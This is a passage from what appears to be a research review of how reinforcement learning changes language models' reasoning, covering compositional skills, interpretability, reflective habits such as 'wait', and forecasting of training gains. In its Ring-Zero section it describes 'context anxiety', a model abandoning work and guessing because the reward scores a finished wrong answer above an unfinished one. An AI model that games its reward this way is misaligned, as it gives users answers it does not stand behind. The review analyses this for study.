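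In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a result that they describe as in tension with Yuan's. They used arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 11 matters, so 7 + 10 gives 6, and disguised the numbers with made-up labels. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A combined problem chained several of these, with each answer used in the next part.

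Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked examples, then used GRPO to train it on combined problems with three to five parts. When the worked examples included some two-part problems, the model improved substantially. When they included only single-part problems, it did not improve at all, even though it had learned the skills that each part required.

Another of their experiments tested whether reinforcement learning could supply a missing method. Some models had first learned only to work forwards from the start, which is awkward when the starting number is unknown. On long problems of that kind, they scored 10.7% before GRPO and 11.0% after. A random guess is right about 9% of the time, so most of the rewards probably went to lucky guesses, which taught the models nothing about working backwards. Models that had seen both methods improved from 47.0% to 95.7% on long problems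 of both kinds, mainly because they learned which method to use for which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method appear in any of their experiments.

#### Training on parts or on whole tasks

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single skills with training on combinations of skills. The tasks involved data structures, such as lists that a program changes step by step. A single-skill problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might start with the same insertion, then ask the model to delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

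Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations often improved its performance on them, but helped little on sequences of insertions and almost not at all on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. Training on sequences improved both. Two models from other developers showed the same pattern on the mixed sequences. The gap between the two kinds of training was widest on tasks that split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. On these tasks, the score of the model trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew, although it did nearly all the separate operations correctly.

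He and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on how often a model fails a combined task:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's average error rate on single-skill problems, and C measures how badly those problems cover the situations that arise in the middle of a longer task. C is at least the number of steps. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the failure rate is at most 20% if coverage is perfect. If some of the situations are five times rarer in training than in the combined tasks, the limit rises to 100%. The model may still do better than that, but its skill at single steps doesn't guarantee it. Going from combined tasks to single skills doesn't have this problem, because a model that completes a whole sequence has usually got the first operation right.

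Wang and colleagues, whose work on multiplying probabilities came up earlier, report results that seem to contradict this. They too trained models only on single operations, for example in a system based on the turns of a Rubik's cube. But of the longer problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable, meaning that the model now succeeded in at least 12.5% of attempts. The average success rate on the problems that became solvable was about 60%. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to more reliable single steps. However, the models may already have had a success rate of up to about 2% on some of these problems before training.

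Along with this improvement, the Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had previously done well, while Qwen models mostly did not.

| Study | Practice at combining before RL | Problems used in RL | Gain on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two-part examples | Three to five parts | Large |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None in the worked examples | Three to five parts | None |
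| He and colleagues | None added by the researchers | Single operations | Little or none |
| He and colleagues | None added by the researchers | Sequences of operations | Large |
| Wang and colleagues | None added by the researchers | Single operations | 22.6% of unsolved problems became solvable |

#### Why the results might differ

The length and variety of the tasks probably explain much of the difference between Wang's results and He's. Wang's problems repeat one kind of operation at most five times, so improvements in single steps help a lot. The problems in He's study are often longer, and many require the model to switch between operations while keeping track of a changing list or tree.

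The comparison by He does not resolve the dispute between Yuan and Krishnamurthy, because Krishnamurthy's models did train on combined problems and still failed without earlier examples. The outcome may depend on whether models can solve some combined problems when training starts. Krishnamurthy's second group went straight from separate problems to chains of at least three parts. Lucky guesses would have earned some rewards, but few of those attempts would have actually combined the parts, so GRPO would have had little of that behavior to reinforce. The models in He's comparison had no such narrow fine-tuning and could probably complete some short sequences from the beginning.

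Yuan's model may have had a similar advantage. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that it was a large pretrained model, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened ways of combining functions that the model had already learned. On this view, reinforcement learning can greatly extend a model's ability to combine skills once the model does so occasionally, but has difficulty getting the model to combine them in the first place. This would also fit the DELTA experiments, where whether the model learned the hard problems depended on which easier problems were chosen.

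This explanation is plausible but untested, since the studies differ in their models, tasks and amounts of training. A direct test would give Krishnamurthy's second group two-part problems during reinforcement learning rather than before it. If the models then learned the longer chains, it would mean that they had lacked a manageable first step, and that worked examples are only one way to provide it.

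### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine how reinforcement learning changes a network's internal activity. Each layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers for every token, and these lists are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent each list as a mixture of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a paragraph break or an arithmetic symbol. Researchers can apply the same dictionary to copies of a model saved during training and track which features become stronger or weaker.

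Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, did this mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. (This is a different Du from the one who studied pretraining loss.) They built one dictionary from the base model and all the copies saved during training, so that it could include features present at only one stage. The model changed smoothly over 600 training steps, and most of the change was in about ten features. The features that grew stronger responded mainly to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

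The researchers then strengthened these features artificially in the base model, without reinforcement learning. Their strict score, like the training reward, required the right answer in the specified format, while their lenient score ignored format.

| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with strengthened features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
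| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Reinforcement learning more than tripled the strict score but barely changed how often the model reached the right answer. Most of the improvement was elicitation, since the model was already reaching many of the right answers but did not present them in a form that the checker accepted. Strengthening the features by hand had much the same effect as training, which is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that these features can cause the improvement.

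Another 2,000 training steps also improved reasoning somewhat. The lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and 98.3% of answers were by then in the required format. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 120 problems, few enough that chance could explain some of the difference.

They also sampled a related base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 29 school mathematics problems that it got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts and succeeded on 23.5% of attempts on average. It could already solve these problems fairly often, so they can't show what happens with problems it almost never solves.

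Some features seemed to matter for the reasoning itself. When the researchers suppressed a small set of features linked to arithmetic in the trained model, its lenient score on school mathematics fell from 35.8% to 24.2%. Suppressing a set linked to formatting made almost no difference. But activating the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that reinforcement learning had added in that comparison. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the base model. Training had therefore partly taught the model to sustain a computation, which a list of stronger and weaker features does not show.

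Finding no new features would not prove that a model had learned no new method, because a new method may use old features in a new order, just as the shortcuts in the invented language use only familiar letters and rules. Du and colleagues also describe a synthetic test, with features known in advance, of whether reinforcement learning can create new ones, but report no results from it.

#### Thirteen features that were inactive at first

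*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the bolder claim that reinforcement learning built some reasoning behaviours from scratch. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition mathematics for 58 steps and tracked features in a middle layer. Thirteen features, which they link to these behaviours, appeared inactive in the first saved copies of the model and became steadily stronger.

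The evidence is weaker than that. "Inactive" here means that a feature scored near zero on a measure of how much more it responds to reasoning words than to other words. A feature that responded equally to both could also score near zero. The researchers built their dictionary of features from the fully trained model alone, so it describes the end of training better than the beginning. They also chose the 13 features from 24,576 because their scores had risen, and among that many features, some scores will rise by chance.

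The four features they describe in detail do not look like new kinds of reasoning either. One responds to the phrase "The final answer is", which is the kind of formatting that Du's group found. The others respond to "we can write", to openings such as "Identify the condition", and to words such as "test" and "using". The base model could surely write all of these already.

Another result from the same study suggests that new features are a poor sign of new ability. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on problems of different difficulty and counted the features that emerged in only one copy. Training on problems that the base model had failed eight times produced 35 such features, while training on problems of medium difficulty produced 4. But the average score on five mathematics tests rose from 30.9% for the base model to only 31.9% after training on the hard problems,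 and to 38.1% after training on the medium ones.

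## Reasoning habits that the reward never mentioned

Reinforcement learning also visibly changes how models reason. Trained models check their work, drop failing approaches, try a second method, and write much more before they answer. These habits are the best-known candidates for untargeted abilities because the reward in zero RL doesn't explicitly include them. But most of them already occur in base models, and few researchers have counted them carefully enough to show when they appeared.

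### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero two rewards of equal weight, one for a right answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. DeepSeek instructed the model to think before answering, but didn't specify how. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's single-attempt success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew steadily longer.

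Partway through training, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" while solving an equation with nested square roots, then went back to the start. DeepSeek's researchers took this as a sign that the model was developing its own problem-solving strategies. They also counted how often it used ten reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "wait". The total rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level, but "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

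The gradual rise may mostly reflect longer answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's answers to 500 mathematics problems were about eight times as long as its base model's. If DeepSeek counted reflective words per answer, they grew no faster than the answers did. The spike in "wait" is harder to explain this way, but it occurred near step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

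### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu's group also looked for self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. They searched its answers to the same 500 problems for 15 phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", leaving out "wait" because it gave too many false positives. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers separately, and the researchers counted a case only if both methods agreed. The base model already reflected on a fair number of problems, writing in one answer, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested also reflected on a fair number. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning strengthened an existing habit.

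DeepSeek's own account of its base model's pretraining data fits this finding. The company says the data included a lot of reasoning in mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many openly available models. They counted a model as using the word if it appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens:

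| Training | Models that use "wait" afterwards |
|---|---|
| Zero RL on a base model that lacks it | 1 of 18 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples, from a base model that lacks it | 13 of 14 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already uses it | 9 of 9 |

In the 18 zero RL runs, accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" and similar opening phrases almost never became common. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released copies from every stage, "wait" became common only after a late stage of pretraining that included reasoning examples. Zero RL then raised its frequency from 4.9 to about 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. A different GRPO recipe applied to the same base model did not increase it.

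These results are about the word "wait", but a model can check its work without writing it. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of R1-Zero in which the model learned to correct itself but never used human-sounding phrases like this. All of Kou's models also had 32 billion parameters or fewer. The study shows that the most famous sign of an "aha moment" usually comes from training data, but it is weaker evidence about where the checking itself comes from.

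### How a habit spreads without its own reward

A habit that the reward doesn't target isn't necessarily new. Suppose a base model checks its work in 2% of its answers, and that 40% of the answers with a check are right, compared with 20% of those without. In a large GRPO group, answers with a check have an average advantage of about +0.49, and those without one about −0.01. Training therefore makes checking more common without rewarding it directly, but the model could already check its work.

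Like rare right answers, a rare habit spreads slowly at first and then faster. This could explain why a word like "wait" would almost never appear for thousands of training steps and then become common.

A model's reasoning habits before training can also affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more than Llama with identical reinforcement learning. Before training, Qwen already verified results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target, while Llama did not. After the researchers gave Llama examples of these habits, it matched or exceeded Qwen's performance under reinforcement learning.

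### Why answers get longer

Longer answers give a model more room to check its work, but answers can also lengthen for less useful reasons. Liu and colleagues point out that standard GRPO divides each answer's update by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token in a 500-token answer receives −0.00116, while each token in a 5,000-token answer receives a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. When the researchers removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, answers still grew longer as the model improved, but they grew less once progress slowed, and wrong answers became much shorter.

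*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a larger model. Answer length stayed flat with the division and grew without it. This may be because removing the division gives long answers more total weight, which encourages longer answers if long answers are more often right. Either way, length depends partly on a technical detail of the update.

Tang and colleagues also found that their model's answers kept getting longer during training, even on easy questions that it had answered correctly at the first attempt. Raising the maximum answer length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but barely increased the reward. Longer answers are therefore poor evidence that a model is reasoning more thoroughly.

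### Does reflection improve the answers?

Liu's group took the problems on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the problems, the reflective answers were no more accurate. A model may be more likely to reflect when an attempt is already going wrong, so this result does not prove that reflection is useless.

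d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, set a stricter test for an "aha moment". Earlier versions of the model must fail the problem and rarely change approach, and in the current version, answers with a change of approach must be right more often than its answers overall. In more than a million answers from small Qwen and Llama models, about 6.3% contained a change of approach. These changes did not become more common during training and usually went with lower accuracy. Cases that met the full definition were extremely rare.

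However, this training raised the main model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%, so the experiment is weak evidence about a run like R1-Zero's. The researchers also raised accuracy on the mathematics test by 8.4 points by telling the models to reconsider answers they had been uncertain about. The models could correct some of their mistakes, but they did not reconsider at the right times.

Kou's team tested this timing directly. They gave OLMo-3 the start of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences:

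| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before zero RL | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After zero RL | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The model became more likely to write "wait" in both cases, but much more so after an error. Reinforcement learning had made it better at noticing mistakes, at least simple arithmetic ones. This is better evidence of an improved ability than a count of reflective words, though the base model could already notice mistakes to some extent.

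Reflection is difficult to measure. Many studies use a language model to label it, as *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) does with GPT-4o for backtracking, verification and two other habits. Kou's team tested two such judges on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. One judge's labels showed genuine revisions falling from 26% to 13% during training, while a panel of experts who labelled the same sentences found a rise from 1% to 16%.

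### Ring-Zero

Tang's group, mainly at Ant Group and Renmin University of China, applied zero RL to a base model with one trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. The reward again covered only the answer and the format. Training had four stages:

1. In the first round of reinforcement learning, the maximum answer length rose from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.
2. The researchers collected the model's shortest right answers, had it cut the redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result.
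3. A second round of reinforcement learning used an update that did not encourage longer answers.
4. A third round trained the model to work within three different length limits.

With one attempt per problem, the model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 after the first stage and 93.5% after the third. The last stage made it more flexible but slightly less accurate.

The researchers also trained a smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, 7.4 billion of them active. After 5,200 steps of the first stage, it solved about 72% of AIME 2024 and 64% of AIME 2025. The larger model reached 89% and 83% in 3,600 steps. But when the researchers fine-tuned the smaller base model on the larger model's answers, its AIME 2024 score rose to 86%. The smaller model could evidently do much of the same reasoning, but its own reinforcement learning had not brought it out.

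#### "Discovery" and "sharpening"

Tang and colleagues also tracked the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. This share rose early in training and then levelled off, while success on a single attempt kept rising. They call the first phase "discovery" and the second "sharpening", and say this resolves the debate over whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve.

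The rise in coverage contrasts with the losses in many smaller models and with the early fall that Yao and colleagues' theory predicts. But a rise in coverage alone doesn't show that the model discovered new methods, as Cheng and colleagues' theory makes clear. Tang's group describes the new patterns as "dormant" in the base model and says that reinforcement learning cannot supply mathematical concepts missing from pretraining. "Discovery" in this sense is close to what this report calls elicitation.

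#### Five habits

According to Tang and colleagues, the trillion-parameter model developed five habits spontaneously:

| Habit | Example |
|---|---|
| Human-sounding remarks | It says it may have had a "brain fart" |
| Structured format | It divides its work into numbered steps with headings |
| Self-verification | It compares a result with a known formula |
| Parallel reasoning | It solves a probability problem a second way before answering |
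| "Context anxiety" | It abandons a long calculation and guesses |

The evidence for each habit is a few selected answers. The researchers do not report how often each habit occurred, in the base model or during training, so we cannot tell whether any was new or appeared abruptly. A separate test found the model's reasoning easier to follow than that of four other models, but it did not measure when the habits appeared. "Parallel" reasoning here means trying one approach after another within a single answer.

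The reward explains "context anxiety" fairly well. A finished right answer earns 2 points, a finished wrong answer in the correct format earns 1, and an answer that runs out of space earns nothing. A model that is running out of space therefore does better to guess, even if the guess is almost certainly wrong. In the published example, the model is asked to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal. It mentions the time it has already spent and guesses 20 (the right answer is 110). Someone who had read the reward rules could have predicted this habit, even though no one asked for it.

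The most striking claim is that the smaller model needed a specially designed reward before it would structure its answers and verify its work, while the larger one did both without it. But a comparison of two sizes can't establish a threshold. If the smaller model verified 5% of its answers and the larger one 60%, for example, a model with 400 billion parameters might verify 30%, which would mean a gradual increase. Two runs at the same size can also turn out differently, as the repeated runs of small networks showed. Qwen2.5-3B verified its work before any reinforcement learning, so this habit doesn't always require a trillion parameters, and pretraining data may matter more than size.

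### Steps first, then plans

Habits such as trying another approach involve planning, whereas arithmetic and substitution involve carrying out a plan. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the two separately in eight models. (This is not the Wang who studied invented algebraic systems.)

To find planning phrases automatically, the researchers took every sequence of three to five words from a large set of correct solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They counted the groups that appeared in the most solutions as planning, including phrases such as "let's try a different approach". They counted everything else as carrying out the plan.

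Early in training, the models quickly became more confident about the ordinary steps. The variety of their planning phrases then increased steadily, along with accuracy and answer length. The researchers measured variety with entropy, which is high when a model uses many phrases about equally often. Four equally common phrases give an entropy of 2 bits. If one phrase makes up 97% of uses and the other three 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

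The 20-step task from earlier suggests that planning would matter later, because better plans earn little reward until the model can carry them out. Suppose training takes a model from choosing a workable plan half the time to choosing one every time. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, its overall success rate rises only from 0.6% to 1.2%. With 99% accuracy per step, the same improvement in planning raises the success rate from 41% to 82%.

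The two phases overlap, however, and the first was short or absent in some stronger models. More varied phrasing also doesn't necessarily mean more varied strategies, and Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen used fewer strategies per question after training. Both findings can be true, because a model can write "let's try a different approach" more often while its answers to any one question increasingly use the same method.

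### Habits or abilities?

Most of these habits are better described as means to an ability than as abilities themselves. Checking matters only if it leads the model to more right answers, and a model can check its work often without catching its mistakes. Many models have also become much better at mathematics without the usual signs of reflection. Noticing errors is the clearest exception, since it is itself an ability, and it improved in OLMo-3.

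None of these habits has been shown to be new, and the evidence that any of them appeared abruptly is weak. Planning phrases gradually became more varied, and the total number of reflective words in R1-Zero's answers also rose gradually. The strongest evidence for an abrupt change is a spike in R1-Zero's use of "wait", but that is one word in one run, and the spike came at about the time DeepSeek changed the length limit. Researchers can test future claims more directly by counting how often a habit appears in the base model and in copies saved throughout training, and by measuring separately whether it helps.

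## How far gains can be forecast

During reinforcement learning, researchers can now predict a model's average score on a large set of problems fairly well, at least when those problems resemble the ones in training. Predicting when a model will gain a particular ability is much harder, although some measurements can provide early signs.

### A curve for the average score

Most forecasts fit a curve to the early part of a training run and then extend it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used this one:

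R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour of use of one of the processors that train neural networks), and R(C) is the average score at that point. R0 is the score before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the score would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the score rises.

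Suppose a model starts at 0.20, has a ceiling of 0.60, and reaches the midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | Score if B = 1 | Score if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

On a graph where each tenfold increase in compute takes up the same distance, the curve is S-shaped, so researchers call it a sigmoid. Its flat beginning makes forecasting hard. With B = 2, the score after 500 hours is 0.201 if the midpoint is at 10,000 hours and 0.200 if it is at 100,000 hours. No ordinary test could tell these scores apart, so a forecaster has to wait until the score has clearly begun to rise.

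### The 100,000-hour run

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They set aside 1,000 randomly chosen problems from a collection of about 53,000 and trained on the rest. Every 100 steps, the model answered each of the 1,000 problems 16 times, and the researchers fitted the curve to its average score.

Their longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half gave a ceiling of 0.645, and one fitted to the whole run gave 0.655. Ceilings from three shorter runs with identical settings varied by up to 0.015, so the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. They forecast proportionally further ahead with a larger model, extending a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. The later scores again followed the curve closely.

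These tests were easier than they sound. According to the fitted curve for the longest run, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would have made 98% by 100,000, so the forecast had to predict only 5% of that gain. For the larger model, the figures were 90% and 98%. The choice of curve still mattered. When the researchers fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the first half of the longest run, the predicted ceiling was 1.0, which would mean solving every problem.

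The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, when scores rise faster and less regularly than they do later. Including those hours barely changed the forecast for the longest run, but early scores from less stable training methods often didn't fit the curve.

Such a forecast holds only for one model and one training method. In one experiment, calculating the network's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In another, letting the model write answers of up to about 32,000 tokens slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. A forecast based only on the curve for short answers would have been too low for what the same model could reach.

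Some runs stopped following the fitted curve. A version of DeepSeek's GRPO method became unstable after about 6,000 hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit before they were finished. In runs with the usual number of answers per step, performance typically fell once 10% to 15% of answers were unfinished, and it did not recover unless someone intervened. The share of unfinished answers gave some warning, but the fitted curve could not have predicted a fall because it can only rise towards its ceiling.

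### Straight lines and larger models

Many training runs end long before the score levels off, and the ceiling is then mostly guesswork. Researchers often use a straight line instead:

R(C) = Rref + b × log10(C/Cref)

Rref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, Cref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this log-linear law as an approximation to the sigmoid before it begins to flatten.

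The line is accurate only over a limited range. In the invented example with B = 1, the sigmoid's slope at its midpoint is about 0.23 per tenfold increase in compute. A line with that slope predicts a score of 0.63 at 100,000 hours, above the ceiling of 0.60. The true score there is 0.56.

Shen and colleagues tested how well pretraining predicts the results of reinforcement learning. They pretrained small language models on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss performed better after reinforcement learning. With more RL compute, the strength of this rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. When the researchers left out one run at a time,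 a formula fitted to the other runs predicted the missing one well.

They found the same pattern in mathematics with 14 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining. A laboratory that has already trained similar models on similar text could therefore forecast roughly how well reinforcement learning will work before running it. But the chess results concern success on the first attempt. The share of puzzles that the larger models solved within 16 attempts hardly changed during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly.

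Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested forecasts from smaller models to a larger one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on mathematics and measured the share of 500 similar problems that each model failed. If L is that share and N is the number of parameters, their law is:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is how efficiently the model learns. If k is 0.1, ten times as much compute reduces failures by about 21%, for example from 50% to 40%. Larger models learn more efficiently, but with diminishing returns:

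k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Kmax is the highest possible efficiency, and N0 is the model size at which efficiency reaches half of Kmax. Tan and colleagues accurately predicted how fast a 72-billion-parameter model would improve using only models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They could also predict the later part of a run from its early steps. This is direct evidence that smaller runs can help predict how larger models will improve, although the 72-billion-parameter model was only a little more than twice the size of the next largest.

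Under Tan's law, scores can keep rising until every problem is solved, while Khatri's data levelled off at around 65%. Both laws fitted their own data very well, so a close fit to past scores is a poor guide to which curve will still hold with much more compute.

### Problems unlike those in training

Khatri's and Tan's main tests used problems from the same collections as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues also tried to forecast scores on other kinds of problems. They fitted both the sigmoid and the straight line to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and programming. They then continued both runs to step 350, almost doubling the total compute.

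Both curves predicted mathematics scores and the average over five tests well. They predicted programming and planning less reliably, and scores on individual tests were more erratic than the average.

The two curves were nearly identical up to step 200, so the first 200 steps gave little indication of whether a run would level off. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run that included programming levelled off, so the sigmoid predicted it better and the straight line predicted too much improvement.

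The fitted ceilings were even less certain. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the model trained on both subjects scored 36.7% at step 200. With compute measured in GPU-hours, the fitted ceiling was 48.5%, about 12 percentage points above that score. Fitting the same scores with compute measured in training steps gave a ceiling of 38.0%, only about one point above it.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why such simple curves work. In it, reinforcement learning shifts the model towards strategies that succeed, and either curve approximates the resulting scores well over a short range of compute. The theory does not show that this holds over longer ranges, and they say that longer forecasts need their own tests.

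Large developers have published less about their forecasts. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning. Success on the training problems rose by about the same amount each time the number of training steps grew by the same factor, whether the model had one attempt or 16. Accuracy also rose smoothly on problems the model had not trained on. This is good evidence that a leading laboratory's model improved gradually, but weaker evidence that the gains were predictable, because Meta does not mention comparing the results with a forecast made before the run.

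Muse Spark's behaviour changed less smoothly. On tests such as AIME, its reasoning became longer, then much shorter, then longer again as its performance improved further. Meta calls this a phase transition and attributes it to a penalty for long thinking.

### From the average to one ability

A smooth average can hide abrupt changes in single skills, and even a correct forecast of the average does not show which skills will change. If a forecast correctly predicts that a model will go from having 50% of 1,000 skills to having 55%, the model will gain about 50 more skills than it loses, but the new ones could be any of the 500 it lacked. If one of them is breaking into computer networks, the developer may be surprised even though the forecast was correct.

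In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that as language models grow and their overall loss falls smoothly, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on a few. They trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy on a task from its past accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

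That is a large improvement, but a forecast with a small average error can still be far off on one task. If it were off by 60 points on one task and by 1.1 on each of the other 65, its average error would still be about 2 points. That one task might be the only one that matters when forecasting a dangerous ability.

A developer can get more specific warning of a new ability by sampling enough answers for very rare successes to show up, training a smaller model directly on the task, or giving partial credit for incomplete solutions.

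### Measuring very rare successes

The most direct method is to measure the success rate while it is still tiny and see whether it is rising. In the earlier model with one adjustable number, a low success rate p grows at a speed proportional to p², so 1/p falls by about the same amount at every step. A forecaster can fit a straight line to measurements of 1/p and see where it reaches zero.

Suppose a model starts with a success rate of 0.1% and 1/p falls by one at each step:

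| Training step | Success rate | 1/p | Chance of no successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 500 | 82% |
| 800 | 0.5% | 200 | 61% |
| 900 | 1% | 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10 | Almost zero |
| 1,027 | 90% | 1 | Almost zero |

A developer who makes only 100 attempts at each check will probably see no successes at step 500, and then an enormous jump around step 1,000. A developer who makes 100,000 attempts will count about 100 successes at the start and 200 at step 500. A line through the reciprocals of those two counts reaches zero at step 1,000, which is when the jump is forecast. Chance variation in the counts would widen the forecast to between about step 820 and step 1,370, but the developer would still know hundreds of steps ahead that a sudden rise was likely, even though the extra attempts don't make the rise any less abrupt.

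GRPO makes 1/p fall faster, but still in a nearly straight line as long as few groups contain more than one success. The training run may also provide the attempts needed to estimate p, without extra sampling. During the long wait in the DELTA experiment, for example, a success rate of 0.1% would have produced about 77 fully correct programs every 100 steps, enough to detect a doubling of the rate.

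Real runs will not follow the line so closely. Training on other problems can speed up or reverse progress, and developers often change the training data or the length limit partway through. An average over many problems can also be misleading, because a few easy ones may account for nearly all the successes. The forecast is most useful when the problems are similar, the training conditions are fixed, and new measurements are frequent.

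#### When sampling finds nothing

If a model has never succeeded at a task, its first success could come soon or much later. After 1,024 failures, its success rate could plausibly be 0.2% or 0.002%, and the lower rate would make the wait about 100 times as long. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 failures in a row.

Sampling a model's answers before training can predict fairly well which problems it will be able to solve afterward. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen's base model 1,024 attempts at each of 377 programming problems, and it solved 238 at least once. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, the model solved 216 of those 238 (91%) with the same number of attempts, but only 12 of the other 139 (9%).

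The exceptions can be large. One of the 12 new problems asks for the fewest switches needed to turn on a set of lamps. The base model failed it all 1,024 times, while the trained model solved it 74 times. On another problem, described earlier, the success rate fell from 37% to zero. So a single measurement of a success rate does not show which way it will move.

The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues support this. On harder puzzles, reinforcement learning often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the model's top three choices. But it also strengthened wrong moves more often on these puzzles than on easy ones. Repeated measurements during training are better evidence than one measurement beforehand, because they show whether the correct answer is becoming more likely.

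### Training a smaller model on the task

A small amount of training on a task can help show whether a model lacks a skill or has it but rarely uses it. Charlie Snell and colleagues used this idea to develop a forecasting method for pretraining in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They fine-tuned small models on a task with varying amounts of data and found that the ability appeared in smaller models than it otherwise would. By extrapolating the trend to zero fine-tuning data, they could in some cases predict whether a model with up to four times as much pretraining compute would have the ability.

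The later chess results suggest why this might work for reinforcement learning too. Pretraining loss predicted the models' scores better after a lot of reinforcement learning than before it. Training made partly hidden differences between the models clearer, so a short trial run may be more informative than testing a model before any reinforcement learning.

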